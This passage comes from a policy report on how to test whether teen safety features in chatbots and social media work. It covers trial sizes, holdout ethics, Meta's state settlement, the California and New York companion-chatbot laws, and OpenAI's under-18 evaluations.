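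The company would then expect about 353 cases in the group without the safeguard and 282 in the group with it. Chance alone typically moves the gap between two such counts by about 25, so a gap of 71 would be fairly convincing. With 10,000 users in each group, it would expect 15 cases without the safeguard and 12 with it, and chance could easily reverse that order.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

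| Share of users affected | Reduction to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a high-risk group) | 20% | 6,700 |
| 0.15% | 50% | 31,000 |
| 0.15% | 20% | 235,000 |
| 0.15% | 10% | 990,000 |
| 0.01% | 20% | 3.5 million |
| 0.15%, with one user in ten using the safeguard | 20% among those who use it | 26 million |

The bottom row applies to parental alerts. If few families link their accounts, even a large benefit to those families barely changes the average.

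OpenAI could run the 235,000-user trial on less than 0.05% of its billion weekly users. Character.AI had about two million known minors before its ban and would have needed nearly a quarter of them. Outside researchers usually can't run a trial that size. Even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which was very large by academic standards, had only 9,386 participants. Outsiders could run the 6,700-user version if they could find enough people at high risk and a developer agreed to switch the safeguard on and off for them.

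Even a large trial can measure the wrong thing. A company would probably count distress with the same software that detects it in conversations. If teenagers learn that certain words alert their parents, they may stop using those words, and the measured rate could fall by 20% without anyone being safer. False alarms also make a real effect harder to detect. If the detector wrongly flags another 0.1% of users in both groups, the same trial needs about 410,000 people per group.

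Asking users directly would avoid some of this, but at a response rate of 0.6%, getting 235,000 answers per group would mean inviting 39 million people in each. It is more practical to log the outcome for everyone and follow a smaller sample closely, trying hard to reach those who don't reply.

### Withholding a safeguard

A holdout experiment is hardest to justify for helpline numbers. Showing a number takes almost no effort, and a more precise estimate of its effect would not justify even one death in the comparison group. Teenagers also can't consent to such a trial in the way adults can, and a company that profits from their attention is a poor judge of what risks to take with them.

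The objection is much weaker for many other safeguards, because nobody knows whether they help. A lonely person could feel rejected by a break reminder at a bad moment, and an alert could lead a teenager to keep quiet. Giving an untested feature to everyone at once is also an experiment, but without a comparison group. Facebook withheld its "meaningful social interaction" ranking from some users for six months, and it seems odd to allow that for a ranking formula but forbid it for a break reminder.

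A company can avoid most of the difficulty by releasing a feature to everyone in stages and choosing at random who gets it first. If OpenAI had switched on its eating-disorder alerts for a random half of linked families in September and for the other half a month later, no family would have received them later than OpenAI had promised, and the company could have compared the two groups for a month. A month is too short to learn much about an eating disorder, but the comparison might show whether parents booked a doctor's appointment or whether teenagers unlinked their accounts.

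Comparing two versions of a safeguard, such as two wordings of a helpline notice, is easier to justify than giving some users no safeguard, because everyone gets some protection. The comparison can show which version is better, but not whether either is better than nothing. If both do harm, the less harmful one will still rank higher.

Whatever the trial's design, someone outside the company should be able to stop it early if one group is clearly doing worse. Medical trials commonly use independent monitoring boards for this. A developer could do the same without showing outsiders anyone's conversations, because the board would need only the totals for each group.

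### What lawsuits revealed about social media

Social-media companies had the users and engineers to run such trials, and they ran some, but the public mostly learned the results from leaks and court cases. TikTok's 5% ceiling on lost screen time, Meta's forecast that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use Take a Break, and the Project MYST survey all came out through litigation. Chapman and Steinberg describe a filing by school districts in late November 2025 that released a large batch of these documents. They also report that internal studies at Meta and TikTok put millions of American minors in categories such as "problematic use".

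Reported enrollment in Meta's parental supervision still varies by source. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, internal Meta data released in litigation showed that less than 1% of young American users were enrolled. The Washington Post's sources had put the figure at under 10% of teenagers on Instagram. Both can be true, but a parent or regulator would draw different conclusions from 9% and 0.9%. Meta could clarify the rate by publishing a dated figure.

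Disclosure through lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to research their own products. The states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Meta sharply cut back internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked its documents in 2021. Sattizahn told the Senate that Meta's lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage. He said they often told him that entire studies couldn't go ahead because having the data would be "risky" for the company.

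He is one witness, and a hostile one, but the incentive he describes is real. A company that tests its safeguard and finds that it fails has created evidence against itself, which it could have avoided by not testing. Requiring companies to publish any research they have done would strengthen that incentive unless they were also required to do the research.

### Meta's agreement with the states

Meta's August 2026 settlement with a coalition of state attorneys general is meant to subject the company to outside checks. The states had accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. The deal could cost Meta up to about $18 billion. According to PPC Land (2026), a federal judge in Oakland signed the consent judgment on 26 August, which gave Meta six months to make the product changes.

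Some of those changes are much stronger than the tools Meta offered before. *An Update on the Harms of Social Media on Teen Mental Health* (Kuntz, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, which teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Prompts will appear after 15 minutes of continuous use and when total use for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes.

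One of the settlement's two arrangements for information is an independent auditor. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says the auditor will have access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, except legally privileged material. The auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general and publish summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Tech Policy Press that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so the public probably won't see the underlying data. According to Kuntz, the auditor will report for five years, and most of Meta's obligations will last ten.

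The other arrangement is a research foundation. Meta says it will "share consented user data with the foundation" to support independent research on teenagers' wellbeing, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Platformer cautions that it isn't yet clear how much freedom the researchers will have. A foundation that can analyse only the data Meta selects is far less useful than one that can ask for a randomised comparison.

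Requiring consent protects privacy but will also skew the data. Suppose 100,000 of a million teenagers are very heavy users. If 5% of them agree to share data and 20% of the others do, the foundation gets data from 5,000 heavy users and 180,000 others. Heavy users would then make up 2.7% of its sample instead of 10%. Researchers could correct for that if Meta also gave them totals for all teenagers, which wouldn't identify anyone.

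The auditor can establish whether the apps close at midnight and whether the two-hour limit counts time on a second account. The foundation is responsible for studying whether teenagers sleep longer, but it will have trouble finding a comparison group once the rules cover nearly every American teenager. Meta could create a comparison group by introducing the night block in randomly chosen areas first, during the six months it has to make the changes. Choosing areas instead of individuals would keep most friends in the same group. None of the published accounts of the settlement mentions such a plan.

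According to Platformer, Meta has threatened to undo some of the features early if YouTube and TikTok don't adopt similar ones, so the states could lose a safeguard before anyone knows whether it was worth having.

### California's and New York's chatbot laws

The settlement covers Instagram and Facebook, not chatbots in general. For those, the best-known American rules are two state laws on companion chatbots.

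New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell every user that the companion isn't human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law doesn't require companies to report any results.

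California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further. An operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and for referring users to crisis services. It must publish the details of this protocol on its website. When it knows a user is a minor, it must show a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use that the user should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

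The three-hour interval is twice the 90 minutes reported for ChatGPT's break reminders, so even fewer teenagers would reach it. The words "knows" and "continuing" could allow the failures described earlier, in which a child keeps an adult account or a timer restarts with each new chat.

SB 243 also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The office will publish the data.

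A count of referrals is very hard to interpret by itself. If a company reports two million in one year and three million in the next, it might have gained users, lowered its detector's threshold, or referred the same people more often, or its users might be in more distress. Readers would also need at least the number of users, the number of different people referred, and an estimate of how many people in crisis got no referral. Even with those figures, the count would show only that the safeguard had activated, as OpenAI says it did more than 100 times in the Raine case.

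SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This requirement covers how a company identifies distress for its report, but not whether a referral led anyone to call. Neither state's law requires a company to show that a safeguard works. Other states have since passed chatbot laws, and some may be stricter.

Adding the word "effective" to a law might not achieve much on its own. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify. Chapman and Steinberg found that companies' risk assessments in the first two years under the act were largely descriptive and had no metrics for effectiveness, although the companies clearly had the data. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act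 over addictive design, including in its risk assessment and countermeasures. A chatbot law would be better if it specified the outcome to measure, the comparison to use and the date for publishing the results.

### OpenAI's under-18 evaluations

OpenAI has started to publish some results without being legally required to. When it launched ChatGPT for Teens, the company said it had added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. The evaluations cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content. Each one tests the model on difficult cases against standards written for teenagers. The launch announcement gave no scores.

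Publishing these evaluations is useful, particularly if OpenAI keeps the cases stable enough to compare models. But they test only the model's replies, and a teenager's protection also depends on whether OpenAI's system recognises them as a minor. If the system recognises 88% of minors and the model answers 95% of hard cases well in teen mode (an invented figure), only about 84% of minors' hard cases get a good answer under the teen rules. OpenAI could accurately report the 95% in a system card while a 13-year-old with an adult account got none of the benefit.

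Almost everything Torney and Radesky list as missing concerns the other links in that chain. They want to know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. They also want outsiders to test the features.

Missed alerts are the hardest of the requested figures to produce, because OpenAI would have to find crises its own software overlooked, for instance by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations with the names removed. The sample would have to be very large, because so few conversations involve a crisis, and strangers would be reading private chats. OpenAI already has records of alert delays and the number of linked accounts. It could publish the number of linked accounts without running an experiment or reading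 any conversations.
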